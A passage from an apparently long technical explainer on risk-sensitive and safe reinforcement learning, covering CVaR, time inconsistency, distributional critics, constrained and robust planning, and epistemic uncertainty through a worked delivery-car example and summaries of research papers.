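CVaR can also be interpreted in terms of errors in the agent's model. CVaR at level α is the lowest average return that an adversary could cause by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, if the adversary can multiply no probability by more than 1/α and the probabilities must still add up to 1. On the main road at α = 0.1, the largest factor is 10, which raises the chance of a crash from 10% to 100% and lowers the average to −30, the same as the average of the worst tenth of trips. At α = 0.2, the largest factor is 5, so the chance of a crash becomes 50% and the average is 0, the same as the average of the worst fifth.

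Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extend this to decisions over time. Their adversary changes the transition probabilities at every step, by a factor $\delta_t$ at step *t*, and along every possible path the factors must satisfy

$$\delta_1\,\delta_2 \cdots \delta_T \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

They prove that the CVaR of the total cost equals the highest expected cost this adversary can cause. Suppose the car may skid at each of two bends, with a probability of 0.1 each time. An adversary with a budget of 10 can make the first skid certain, but that uses the whole budget, so it cannot make the second any likelier. Standard robust planning is much more pessimistic because it lets the worst happen at every step.

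An agent that is averse to risk from chance is therefore also protected against some errors in its probabilities. This is the school's strongest theoretical argument. But the adversary can only multiply probabilities, so it cannot raise a probability of zero, as *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) points out. If the car's model gives ice a probability of zero, the car makes no allowance for ice at any level of α.

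### A plan that stops being best halfway

If the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can plan without trial and error. The usual method is *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the end. For every state it computes the best average return still available, using the *Bellman equation*

$$V(s) = \max_a \Bigl[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Bigr].$$

This works because the average of a total can be built from the averages of its parts, whereas CVaR can't be built up in the same way.

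Suppose the car maximizes its CVaR at 0.5, which is its average return over the worst half of its trips. On half of all trips the road is clear and the car earns 100. On the other half it meets roadworks and must choose between a detour, which earns 20, and a narrow lane, which earns 0 or 50 with equal probability. The trips with roadworks are the worst half, and they earn an average of 20 with the detour and 25 with the lane, so the best plan before setting out is to take the lane.

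When the car reaches the roadworks, it applies the same measure to what lies ahead. The worst half of outcomes in the lane earns 0, while the detour earns 20, so the car now prefers the detour. If it follows that preference on every trip, its original measure falls from 25 to 20. The worst half of the trips that meet roadworks is only the worst quarter of all trips, so the car is more cautious than the original measure requires, even though nothing unexpected has happened and its attitude to risk is the same.

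This is *time inconsistency*. Entropic risk avoids it, at least without discounting, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Rewards already earned therefore multiply the score of every remaining option by the same factor, without changing how the options rank. Researchers have tried three remedies for CVaR.

**Tracking the reward so far.** CVaR can also be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_b \Bigl\{\, b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\, b - R)\bigr] \Bigr\}.$$

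For a fixed threshold *b*, the agent minimises its average shortfall below *b*, and dynamic programming handles averages well. The agent's state needs one extra number, the amount it must still earn to reach *b*. An outer search then finds the best threshold. In the roadworks example, *b* = 50 is an optimal threshold. When the car reaches the roadworks, it compares an average shortfall of 25 in the lane with 30 on the detour, so it keeps to its plan. Muni and colleagues credit Bäuerle and Ott (2011) with this solution, and *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) still uses it. However, the extra number is continuous, so even a small problem has infinitely many states.

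**Nesting the measure.** The agent can instead apply CVaR at every step, to the CVaR of the next step. Researchers call this *nested* or *dynamic* risk, in contrast to the *static* risk of the total. The agent's plans then stay consistent, and in the example it takes the detour from the outset. However, the caution compounds with each step. Rigter illustrates this with two coin flips that lead to four equally likely costs, the highest two being 2 and 4. Static CVaR at 0.5 averages these two to give 3. Nested CVaR takes the worst half of the worst half, which is 4. After ten flips, it would consider only one path in 1,024. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) notes that static risk is often more intuitive. It is also what a person usually means by the worst tenth of trips.

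**Tracking the risk level.** Chow, Tamar and colleagues add the current risk level α to the state. In the example, α starts at 0.5 and rises to 1 if the car meets roadworks, so the car maximises its average there and takes the lane. Since α lies between 0 and 1, a planner can divide it into a grid. They tested this on a map of 3,312 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move cost 1, a collision cost 40, and 5% of moves went in a random direction. After planning, they shifted each obstacle by one cell with a probability of one half. The planner that minimised average cost failed on more than 120 of 400 runs, while the one that used CVaR at 0.11 failed on 5, and its successful runs cost only about 4% more. The theorem about reweighting doesn't strictly cover this test, because a moved obstacle creates collisions that were impossible on the old map. The CVaR planner seems to have failed less often because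 its routes left more room around obstacles.

### What went wrong with tracking the risk level

Chow, Tamar and colleagues also stated theorems that their method finds the optimal policy for every risk level at once, and many later papers relied on these theorems. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) disproved them in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, using a counterexample with a single decision.

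The agent starts in one of two equally likely states and maximizes CVaR at level 0.5. In the first state, it chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and earns 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, it earns 10. If it takes the certain 0, the worst half of runs earns 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that lose 50 and another 30% that earn 10, for an average of −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the dynamic program computes 4.

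The dynamic program gets the order of moves wrong. A real agent has to settle on a policy before the adversary picks the worst reweighting, but in the dynamic program the agent chooses its action after seeing how much weight the adversary has put on the first state. If the weight is below 0.6, the certain 0 keeps the overall average above 4, and if it is above 0.6, the gamble does, so the adversary can never push the average below 4. A finer grid doesn't help, because the error doesn't come from rounding.

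Hau and colleagues list several algorithms that lose their claimed optimality, including one by Rigter and colleagues, and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. Methods that track the reward accumulated so far are unaffected. Godbout and Durand later proved that the computed value of a policy that depends on the risk level is never below its true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also constructed a problem in which no single policy of this kind, found by any algorithm, is optimal for every starting risk level, and they advise training a separate policy for each level of interest.

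Work in 2026 has returned to tracking the reward accumulated so far. Muni and colleagues identify two practical faults in the older version. The agent receives no learning signal until the end, when the final shortfall is known. Also, repeated updates from any bounded initial guess make the planner's value estimates converge to zero everywhere, which leaves them uninformative.

Muni and colleagues' new Bellman equation rewards the agent at each step for the change in its remaining shortfall. With a threshold of 50, a first reward of 20 counts in full and leaves a shortfall of 30. If the next reward is 40, only 30 of it counts, because the rest lies above the threshold. They prove that the updates now converge to the right values from any bounded starting point. A grid over the extra number gives upper and lower bounds on the exact solution, and one run covers all risk levels. This doesn't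 conflict with Godbout and Durand's result, which concerns policies that track the risk level. The method still needs a grid, so it doesn't extend directly to a robot with a camera.

### Learning the whole distribution

An agent without a model has to estimate risk from experience. An ordinary critic is of little use for this, since it predicts only the average return. *Distributional reinforcement learning* trains a critic to predict the whole probability distribution *Z* of future returns, by making the two sides of

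$$Z(s,a) \;\overset{D}{=}\; r + \gamma\, Z(s',a')$$

match. The *D* means that both sides have the same distribution. To update its prediction for one step, the agent takes the distribution predicted for the next step, multiplies every return in it by γ, and adds the reward just received. Suppose the reward is 5, γ is 0.9, and the critic predicts that the next step leads to a return of 20 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. The new target is then 23 with probability 0.9 and −85 with probability 0.1. Over many samples, the critic learns the mixture of such targets. For a fixed policy, the true return distribution is the only one that this update leaves unchanged, as *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out.

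A neural network can't output an arbitrary distribution, so designers choose a simpler form. A *categorical* critic uses a fixed list of possible returns and learns the probability of each. If the list has steps of 10, the target return of 23 falls between 20 and 30. The training program splits that return's probability of 0.9 between the two entries, giving more to the nearer one (0.63 for 20 and 0.27 for 30), which preserves the average. It then adjusts the network towards these probabilities.

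A *quantile* critic instead fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. With ten outputs, the first estimates the middle of the lowest tenth of returns, the second the middle of the next tenth, and so on. To learn the first, which is the return that 5% of outcomes fall below, the program moves the estimate down with a weight of 0.95 for each target below it and up with a weight of 0.05 for each target above it. These moves balance when 5% of the targets lie below the estimate.

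If such a critic outputs ten quantiles, CVaR at 0.2 is the average of the lowest two, and the agent picks the action with the highest average. For the main road, an accurate critic outputs one quantile of −30 and nine of 30. The lowest two average 0, so the agent prefers the back road with its certain 20.

However, an agent that does this at every step is time-inconsistent. At the roadworks it would apply the level of 0.5 afresh and take the detour. Muni and colleagues cite a proof by Lim and Malik (2022) that several well-known distributional methods of this kind optimise neither static nor nested risk. Such an agent may still be safer in practice than one that maximises the average, but a level of 0.1 doesn't make it optimise for the worst tenth of its episodes. Adding the reward so far to the agent's state fixes the inconsistency here too.

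A third kind of critic assumes that returns follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution and learns only its mean and variance. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) uses this critic because CVaR then has a simple formula. During training, the policy receives a new random risk level each episode, so one network learns to drive at any level of caution. A Gaussian has thin tails and a single peak, so it models crashes poorly. The paper defends the choice by arguing that a collision has a fixed penalty, which limits how large a loss can be.

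### Risk measures inside the constraint

The two schools meet in methods that limit the CVaR of cost, such as the one in the work on percentile criteria by Chow and colleagues. Write *C* for the total cost of an episode and ν for a threshold on it. Their method, restated for an agent that maximises return, looks for a balance point of

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda \Bigl( \nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\, C - \nu)\bigr] - d \Bigr).$$

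The training program adjusts ν, λ and the policy together. It moves ν until a fraction α of episodes cost more than ν. It updates λ as in the ordinary Lagrangian method, but compares the budget *d* with the estimated CVaR instead of the average cost. It changes the policy to increase reward and reduce cost above ν, so an episode that costs less than ν adds nothing to the penalty. In versions with a critic, the state also includes the cost so far. Chow and colleagues prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy.

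They treat a *chance constraint* in the same way. It limits the probability that the total cost reaches a given level, and they recommend it where failure is clear-cut, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. Because it limits value at risk, it doesn't account for how far the cost exceeds that level.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, bring the idea to deep reinforcement learning. The name stands for Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic. It builds on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. A second critic predicts the mean μ and the variance *v* of the future cost after each action. If future cost is Gaussian, its CVaR is

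$$\mu + \frac{\phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\bigr)}{\alpha}\,\sqrt{v},$$

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard Gaussian. At α = 0.1 the fraction is about 1.75, so the critic adds 1.75 standard deviations to the mean. The policy maximises predicted reward minus a safety weight times this estimate, and the training program raises the weight when the estimate is over budget.

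The Gaussian assumption can produce large errors. In the earlier example of ten bad episodes in a hundred, the cost has a standard deviation of 30, and the formula gives a CVaR of about 63 at level 0.1, when the true value is 100. So the agent would wrongly appear to meet a budget of 70. Later versions therefore use a quantile critic. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that the safety weight still depends on the critic's estimate. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small and the agent violates the constraint.

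In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues instead track the actual cost so far and penalise only episodes that exceed the limit. In their example, two routes earn 8 at a cost of 5, a third earns 3 at a cost of 3, and the limit is 4. A Lagrangian penalty applies to every route, so the third becomes the best only when the penalty weight exceeds 2.5. If only violations are penalised, a weight above 1 is enough. They prove that a large enough penalty always yields a policy within the limit on expected cost. With a slightly different penalty, the method solves a problem that constrains the average excess over the limit, which is closely related to CVaR.

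These methods measure the risk of whole episodes. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, instead apply CVaR and related measures to the rewards of single steps, pooled over time, in both the objective and the constraints. Once the threshold is fixed, the problem is an ordinary CMDP with a modified reward, so the zero duality gap of Paternain and colleagues still holds under a further condition. They note that earlier work with CVaR of the total return could not show such an exact link between the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version. However, pooling discards which episode each step came from. Discounting aside, the measure cannot distinguish ten episodes with 100 unsafe steps each from 100 episodes with ten each.

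Entropic risk can serve as a constraint too. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) want an agent to stay inside a set of safe states, which the designer must still specify. The chance of staying safe for many steps is the product of the chances at each step, so a car that stays safe with probability 0.999 at each step has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps. This product is also the exponential of a sum of logarithms, so keeping the agent safe for as long as possible becomes an entropic problem in which the reward at each step is the logarithm of that step's survival chance.

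### Spread in the returns and doubt about the data

A standard distributional critic estimates how much returns vary from one episode to the next, given the data it was trained on. It doesn't represent uncertainty about whether those data are complete. Suppose the delivery car has driven the main road ten times. Since it crashes on one trip in ten, there is a 35% chance that it has not crashed yet. If it hasn't, a critic that fits those ten trips predicts a return of 30 with no spread, and would predict the same after ten million trips without a crash. CVaR is then 30 at every level, so the car takes the main road however risk-averse its designer made it.

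The same is true of the variance in WCSAC, which describes variation in cost. On a road unlike any in the training data, either kind of critic still outputs a distribution, but its training does not ensure that the distribution is wide.

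## The case for caution about what the agent does not know

If a delivery car has never crashed and therefore estimates the probability of a crash as zero, neither CVaR nor a budget on average cost protects it, because its predicted cost from crashes is zero. Both safeguards take a probability distribution as given, so both fail when it is wrong. The third position in safe reinforcement learning is that an agent should first measure how well its data support the distribution, and be cautious where they support it poorly.

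Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, argue that aversion to what the agent does not know makes more sense for autonomous driving than the usual aversion to chance, because such systems are nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. The claim that they are nearly deterministic is more plausible for an empty road than for city traffic.

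### A shortcut, a detour and ten clean drives

Suppose a delivery car can take a detour with a certain return of 6, or a shortcut with a return of 10 if the car arrives and 0 if it crashes. The designer allows crashes on at most 5% of trips. A constrained car takes the route with the highest average return among those within this limit. A risk-averse car has no such limit and takes the route with the highest CVaR at 0.1.

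First suppose long experience has shown that the crash rate is 4.5%. The constrained car takes the shortcut, which is within budget and pays 9.55 on average. For the risk-averse car, the worst tenth of trips consists of the 4.5% that crash and another 5.5% that arrive, so the shortcut has a CVaR of

$$\frac{0.045 \times 0 + 0.055 \times 10}{0.1} = 5.5 .$$

This is less than 6, so the risk-averse car takes the detour. For any known crash rate *p* up to 10%, the shortcut's CVaR is 10 − 100*p*, which falls below 6 once *p* passes 4%. The CVaR therefore works like a crash limit of 4% here, and the two cars take different routes only when the known rate is between 4% and 5%.

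Suppose nobody knows the crash rate, and the car has driven the shortcut ten times without a crash. The rate that best fits these data is 0%. Under that estimate, the shortcut always gives a reward of 10, so both cars take it. But if the true rate were 4.5%, there would still be a 63% chance of ten drives without a crash.

A Bayesian designer could start from a uniform prior, which treats every crash rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* clean drives, the posterior density of the crash rate is

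$$(n+1)(1-p)^n ,$$

and its average is 1/(*n* + 2). After ten clean drives the average is 1/12, or 8.3%, which is over budget, so the constrained car takes the detour. The predicted return is 0 with probability 1/12 and 10 otherwise. Its CVaR is 10 − 100/12, or about 1.7, so the risk-averse car takes the detour as well.

The figure of 1/12 pools chance and ignorance. To be cautious about ignorance alone, the designer can look at the worst tenth of the posterior, which here covers crash rates above 18.9%, and average over it:

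$$1 - \tfrac{11}{12}\times 0.1^{1/11} \approx 0.26 .$$

A crash rate of 26% is five times the budget, so a car that has to keep this figure within the budget takes the detour. A car that applies the same caution only to its return takes the shortcut, because even at a crash rate of 26% the shortcut returns about 7.4 on average, compared with 6 for the detour. It would prefer the detour only if the crash rate exceeded 40%. Caution about what the agent does not know therefore changes the choice here only when it applies to the crash rate itself, which is an argument for keeping the constrained school's separate cost.

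The table shows how the figures change with more data. The last row assumes that the true crash rate is 4.5% and that the car has driven the shortcut so often that nothing is left to learn.

| Evidence | Average crash rate | Crash rate in the worst tenth of the posterior | CVaR at 0.1 of predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clean drives | 8.3% | 26% | 1.7 |
| 30 clean drives | 3.1% | 10% | 6.9 |
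| 100 clean drives | 1.0% | 3% | 9.0 |
| Unlimited data | 4.5% | 4.5% | 5.5 |

After 100 clean drives, even the worst tenth of the posterior is within budget, so the cautious car takes the shortcut, as it would have after 64. Data remove this kind of caution but not aversion to chance. In the last row, the risk-averse car has nothing left to learn about the shortcut, yet it still gives up an average of 3.55 per trip to avoid it, however long it drives.

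### Splitting the variance

To treat chance and ignorance differently, an agent has to measure them separately. Write μ for one candidate model of the environment, such as one possible crash rate. The variance of the return *R* then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid \mu)\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}_\mu\bigl(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \mu]\bigr).$$

Depeweg and colleagues (2018), whom Eriksson and Dimitrakakis discuss, split risk into two parts for a neural network that models the environment. The first part is the spread of returns within a model, averaged over the models, and it measures chance. The second is the spread between the models' average returns, and it measures the agent's ignorance.

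After ten clean drives on the shortcut, chance contributes 7.05 to the variance for a single trip and ignorance contributes 0.59, so more than nine tenths of the variance is chance. Ignorance accounts for almost nine tenths if the car then takes the shortcut 100 times without learning from the results. Good and bad luck partly cancel between trips, so chance contributes 100 times as much to the variance of the total, or about 705. A high crash rate would affect every trip, so ignorance contributes 10,000 times as much, or about 5,900.

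With neural networks, designers often use an ensemble to estimate the two parts. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses one network with several output heads, each predicting the quantiles of the return. It measures ignorance by the distance between the heads' distributions, or by how much their CVaR estimates vary. It measures chance by the spread of the low quantiles after averaging them over the heads.

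Designers then use the measured epistemic uncertainty in different parts of the algorithm, as the survey in *BCPPO* (2026) shows. Bayesian CPO propagates it through a learned transition model. Another method adds the spread of an ensemble of cost estimates to their mean, so the predicted cost rises where the estimates disagree. *BCPPO* itself uses a PID controller to hold the mean cost estimate to the budget, without adding uncertainty to that estimate, and separately penalises the policy when the critics disagree. Stachowicz and Levine apply CVaR to the pooled ensemble, which makes their rally car's policy averse to both randomness and epistemic uncertainty.

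### Risk measures over a posterior

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis object that Depeweg and colleagues consider risk only in individual rewards, and they measure the risk of the total return instead. Where an agent applies the risk measure decides what it is averse to. An agent that applies it to the return of each episode is averse to chance. An agent that first averages the return within each model, and then applies the risk measure across models, is averse only to ignorance. With entropic risk, its objective is

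$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}_\mu\Bigl[e^{-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid\mu]}\Bigr].$$

Once the posterior concentrates on a single model, this becomes the ordinary average return. They also define a CVaR of this kind, which averages the expected return over the worst part of the posterior. For the shortcut after ten clean drives, this CVaR is the 7.4 given above, while the CVaR of the pooled return is 1.7.

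Their planning algorithm keeps a separate value for every state in every model. For each action, it computes the value under each model and combines these values with the risk measure. It then picks the best action and updates each model's values as if the agent will take it.

The experiments gave weak support. In a small grid world, the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically. In an option-pricing task, the CVaR agent and the agent with the mildest entropic risk aversion were too cautious, while two agents with stronger entropic settings behaved much like an ordinary one. In theory the stronger settings should have produced more caution, so training noise may have affected the results more than the risk measure did.

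*Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2020) gives a cleaner demonstration. Its *soft-robust* method maximises the average return over all models, subject to a lower limit on the entropic objective described above, which it enforces with the Lagrangian method. At each update, it draws several models from the posterior, simulates the policy in each, and adjusts the policy and the multiplier.

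They tested it on Cart-Pole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole. The motion is deterministic, so all the uncertainty was about the model. An agent with ordinary risk aversion had returns as variable as a risk-neutral agent's, because the motion had no randomness for it to avoid. The soft-robust agent more than halved the variance, with an average return close to the risk-neutral agent's. In an inventory task with both kinds of uncertainty, ordinary risk aversion did nearly as well as the soft-robust method.

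This shows that aversion to chance can miss the uncertainty that matters. But this method places its limit on return, so, like the car with the 26% crash rate, it protects against a harm only to the extent that the harm lowers the return.

### Planning that includes future learning

The methods so far treat the posterior as fixed while the agent acts. A *Bayes-adaptive* Markov decision process includes the history of observations, and therefore the agent's current posterior, in the state. A plan can then depend on what the agent will have learned by each step, so the planner can calculate the value of information.

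Suppose another shortcut is equally likely to be open, with a reward of 10, or blocked, with a reward of 0. For a single trip the detour is better, because its reward is 6 and the shortcut's average reward is only 5. Over ten trips, the car can try the shortcut once and then keep to the better route. Its total reward is then 100 if the shortcut is open and 54 if it is blocked, an average of 77, compared with 60 for ten detours.

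Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the CVaR of the total return in such a process. They prove that this protects against chance and ignorance together. The proof extends the adversary from the work of Chow, Tamar and colleagues, who let it change transition probabilities within a total budget. Here the adversary can also multiply the prior probability of a model by a factor δ. For every model and every path through it, the factors must satisfy

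$$\delta\;\xi_1\,\xi_2\cdots\xi_H \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha},$$

where $\xi_t$ is the factor for the transition at step *t*. The adversary divides one budget between making bad models likelier and making bad luck likelier.

The ordinary shortcut after ten clean drives shows the difference when the posterior replaces the prior. With α = 0.1, an adversary that can change only the probabilities of the models raises the overall chance of a crash from 8% to 26%. An adversary that can also change the chance of a crash within each model raises the overall chance to 83%, which gives the CVaR of 1.7.

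Rigter and colleagues find a policy by searching a tree of possible futures in which the agent, the adversary and chance take turns. They tested this method on a simulated car crossing a network with four types of road, whose travel times the agent knows only through a prior. For each of 2,000 test episodes, they drew new true travel times from that prior. Their method reached a CVaR of 27.8 at the 0.2 level, compared with 21.5 for a Bayes-adaptive planner that maximised the average return and 20.4 for a CVaR planner that replaced all the models with their average. But its mean return was lower, at 38.3 compared with 50.2 for the Bayes-adaptive planner.

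The search records the adversary's remaining budget in the agent's state, a decomposition that Hau and colleagues later disproved. The method can therefore no longer be claimed to find the best policy, though its measured returns don't depend on that claim. It also has to compute a posterior at every chance node of the tree, which rules out complex priors.

Risk aversion can also make information worthless to an agent, which may then never collect the data that could remove its epistemic caution. In the worst tenth of cases, the untested shortcut is blocked, and testing it leaves the car with 54 instead of 60. A car that maximises CVaR at level 0.1 therefore takes ten detours and never learns whether the shortcut is open. Testing is worthwhile only at CVaR levels above 0.575. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis also concluded that risk-averse policies explore less.

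### A budget that holds in every plausible model

Robust methods dispense with the posterior and use a set 𝒫 of models that the designer considers plausible. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* sets out the constrained version. With costs in place of its constraint rewards, it is

$$\max_\pi \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_r(\pi,P) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_{c_i}(\pi,P)\le d_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

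A policy qualifies only if its expected cost is within budget in every model in the set. The worst model for the reward can differ from the worst model for a cost. For example, a delivery car may earn the least in a model with heavy traffic and crash the most in one with fast, empty roads.

Rigter notes that robust planning is neutral towards chance because it averages over random outcomes within each model. His main criticism is that it can be too conservative, sacrificing performance in the great majority of cases to guard against one very unlikely model.

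Computational limits make robust planning more conservative. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the robust problem is NP-hard for general sets of models, even convex ones. To make the problem tractable, researchers usually assume *rectangularity*, which means that the worst case in one state doesn't restrict the worst case in another. Suppose a storm has closed one of two bridges and the car doesn't know which. A rectangular set also includes a world in which both are closed, so the planner has to prepare for that too.

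Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the worst-case calculation with a sample. Their program draws several models consistent with the data and looks for the highest-return policy that meets a slightly tightened budget in all of them. Suppose it draws ten crash rates for the original shortcut from the posterior and requires all of them to be below 5%. All ten would be below 5% about once in 4,500 attempts after ten clean drives, and about 19 times in 20 after 100 clean drives.

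To deal with an agent that never learns, they also add a second constraint that requires each episode to yield enough information. This constraint has no effect if the safe policy with the highest return is already informative enough.

Their safety guarantee requires the designer to supply a starting model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy must be safe in every model within that bound. They write that no policy can be certified as safe without such assumptions. The proof can also require many samples, although they found that far fewer were enough in practice.

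When an agent can learn only from a fixed dataset, its designer can use an ensemble of critics to build a set of plausible action values. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this set from the critics' estimates for all the actions in a state, and optimises the policy against it.

### When dynamic programming works

Robust planning is popular partly because dynamic programming can solve it. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) prove that this is true of hardly any other way of handling epistemic uncertainty. Like Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, they consider an agent that averages its return within each model and applies a risk measure across models. They determine which risk measures satisfy a Bellman equation over the ordinary states.

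Even the plain average can come out wrong, as one of their examples shows. Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step that it starts in working order, and survives each step with an unknown probability that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, the average value over all models is 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. A planner that uses the average survival probability of 1/2 at every step calculates 1.333. This is too low because a machine that has survived one step is more likely to be reliable, which raises its average survival probability to 2/3.

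The theorem covers risk measures that depend only on the distribution of returns and never rank a return that is always lower above one that is always higher. If the true model stays the same, only the worst case and the best case satisfy the Bellman equation. If the model is redrawn at every step, the average does too. CVaR, value at risk and entropic risk don't satisfy it in either setting. Even the worst case satisfies it only if the uncertainty in different states is independent, an assumption that also mattered for both bridges.

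Entropic risk is consistent over time when it measures chance, but not when it measures ignorance about a fixed model. This undercuts Russel and colleagues' argument that time consistency lets their policy ignore history.

The result limits one family of algorithms, but the other objectives can still be used. Benyamine and colleagues suggest three ways around it: adding information to the state, applying a nested risk measure at each step, or improving the policy directly by gradient descent. Bayes-adaptive planning takes the first approach by adding the posterior to the state. The machine's survival probability is then 1/2 at the first step and 2/3 at the second, and the Bellman equation for the average holds again. Planning this way is difficult because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

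### A hazard with few observations

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) tested in October whether CVaR is enough when data on a hazard are scarce. The method represents ignorance with a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that the evidence leaves plausible, and minimises CVaR under the worst distribution in it. This accounts for ignorance about the probabilities as well as the chance that CVaR captures once they are fixed.

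In their driving task, a car crosses a grid to reach a goal with a reward of 40. Each step subtracts 1 from the return, and a crash subtracts 8 and ends the drive. The direct road takes 8 steps and passes through three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash. On this road the car crashes on 27% of drives, but its average return is still 20.4. A 26-step detour always returns 14. The car plans from a fixed dataset with 1,000 observations of every safe cell and only *k* of each hazard cell.

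They compared three cars. The first maximised the average return, using the observed crash frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. The second used the same frequencies but maximised CVaR at 0.1. The third, the credal car, considered every crash probability that made the data at least 15% as likely as the best-fitting one did. With no crashes on record, this includes probabilities of up to 85% after one observation, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty.

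The first car nearly always took the direct road. The second took it when the hazard cells had few observations, because with no crash on record its estimated crash probability was zero. The credal car did not crash at any value of *k*.

The result was the same on a larger map, where the direct route crossed twelve hazard cells, each with a crash probability of 1.2%. The car with plain CVaR still drove through them when it had 67 observations of each cell. With 90 it did so for 73% of the datasets, and it was reliably safe only with 167 or more. A cell with this crash probability shows no crashes in 67 observations about 45% of the time, which helps explain the delay. The credal car took the detour from the first observation.

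The experiment isolates the effect well, since the second and third cars differ only in how they treat the crash probabilities. But the detour was the right choice for CVaR at every value of *k*, so a car that always avoided hazard cells would have done equally well. The task doesn't test whether the credal car would return to a shortcut that proves safe. Its use of the detour suggests that it would, since it drove through 25 detour cells that could each still have had a crash probability of 0.2% after 1,000 clean observations.

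Löhr and colleagues observed caution fading as data accumulated in a simulated hospital, where a program sends patients home, treats them for flu or admits them to intensive care. An unusual form of sepsis was rare in the training data. With six examples of it, the credal method had a CVaR of cost of 6.7, against 10.2 for a program that trusted its best estimate, but its average cost was higher, at 1.97 against 1.63. With 30 examples, the CVaRs were 6.5 and 7.4, so the benefit was much smaller.

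In a grid, the car can measure what it doesn't know by counting its visits to each cell. A car with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so it has to rely on a learned measure of uncertainty, which may be badly wrong. Löhr and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten networks to classify images of blood cells and then tested it on breast scans. In about 97% of comparisons between a breast scan and a blood cell, the networks disagreed less about the breast scan. The researchers' own method, which compares each new image directly with the training images, assigned higher uncertainty to the breast scan in 98% of comparisons.

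That test involved image classifiers and an extreme change in what the images showed, but reinforcement learning agents use ensembles for the same purpose. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) names the reliability of its epistemic uncertainty estimates as its major limitation.

### When averaging over models is enough

The Bayesian argument that only the overall probability matters for a single bet also counts against this approach. An agent could average the models' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. In the shortcut example, a uniform prior was enough to make both cars take the detour.

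The objection is correct for a single trip. It also holds for an agent that maximises its average return over many trips, as long as the agent updates its posterior as it goes and accounts for future learning when it plans. Such an agent will even test an unknown route when the information is worth the expected loss in return.

The objection fails if the agent averages the models into one and plans as if the result were true, because repeated accidents are independent in the averaged model. Suppose the car takes the shortcut ten more times after its ten clean drives. If the crash rate were known to be 1/12, the probability of four or more crashes would be 0.7%. Under the posterior it is 3.5%, because a high crash rate would affect all ten trips.

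Rigter and colleagues measured the consequences in a betting game. A player starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The prior gives an average chance of winning of 10/11, but allows for the possibility that the game is rigged against the player. The probability of losing all six rounds is one in 1.8 million under the averaged model, which uses only that average chance, but about one in 54 under the full prior. At a CVaR level of 0.03, a planner that used the averaged model had a CVaR of 0, so it lost everything in the worst 3% of games. Their method hardly ever bet and kept almost exactly its 10 units. At a level of 0.2, the two methods had similar CVaRs, 19.3 and 20.1, so the averaged model was adequate for a less extreme tail.

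The answer also depends on the prior. Suppose the delivery car's designer had started with a prior that put the average crash rate at 10% and counted for only as much as one drive. After ten clean drives, the average would be 0.9%, within the 5% budget, and the constrained car would take the shortcut. The worst tenth of the posterior would still average about 7%, which is over the budget. Credal sets avoid the prior, but the designer has to choose a cutoff for which crash rates count as plausible, and a cutoff of 15% is no less arbitrary than a prior.

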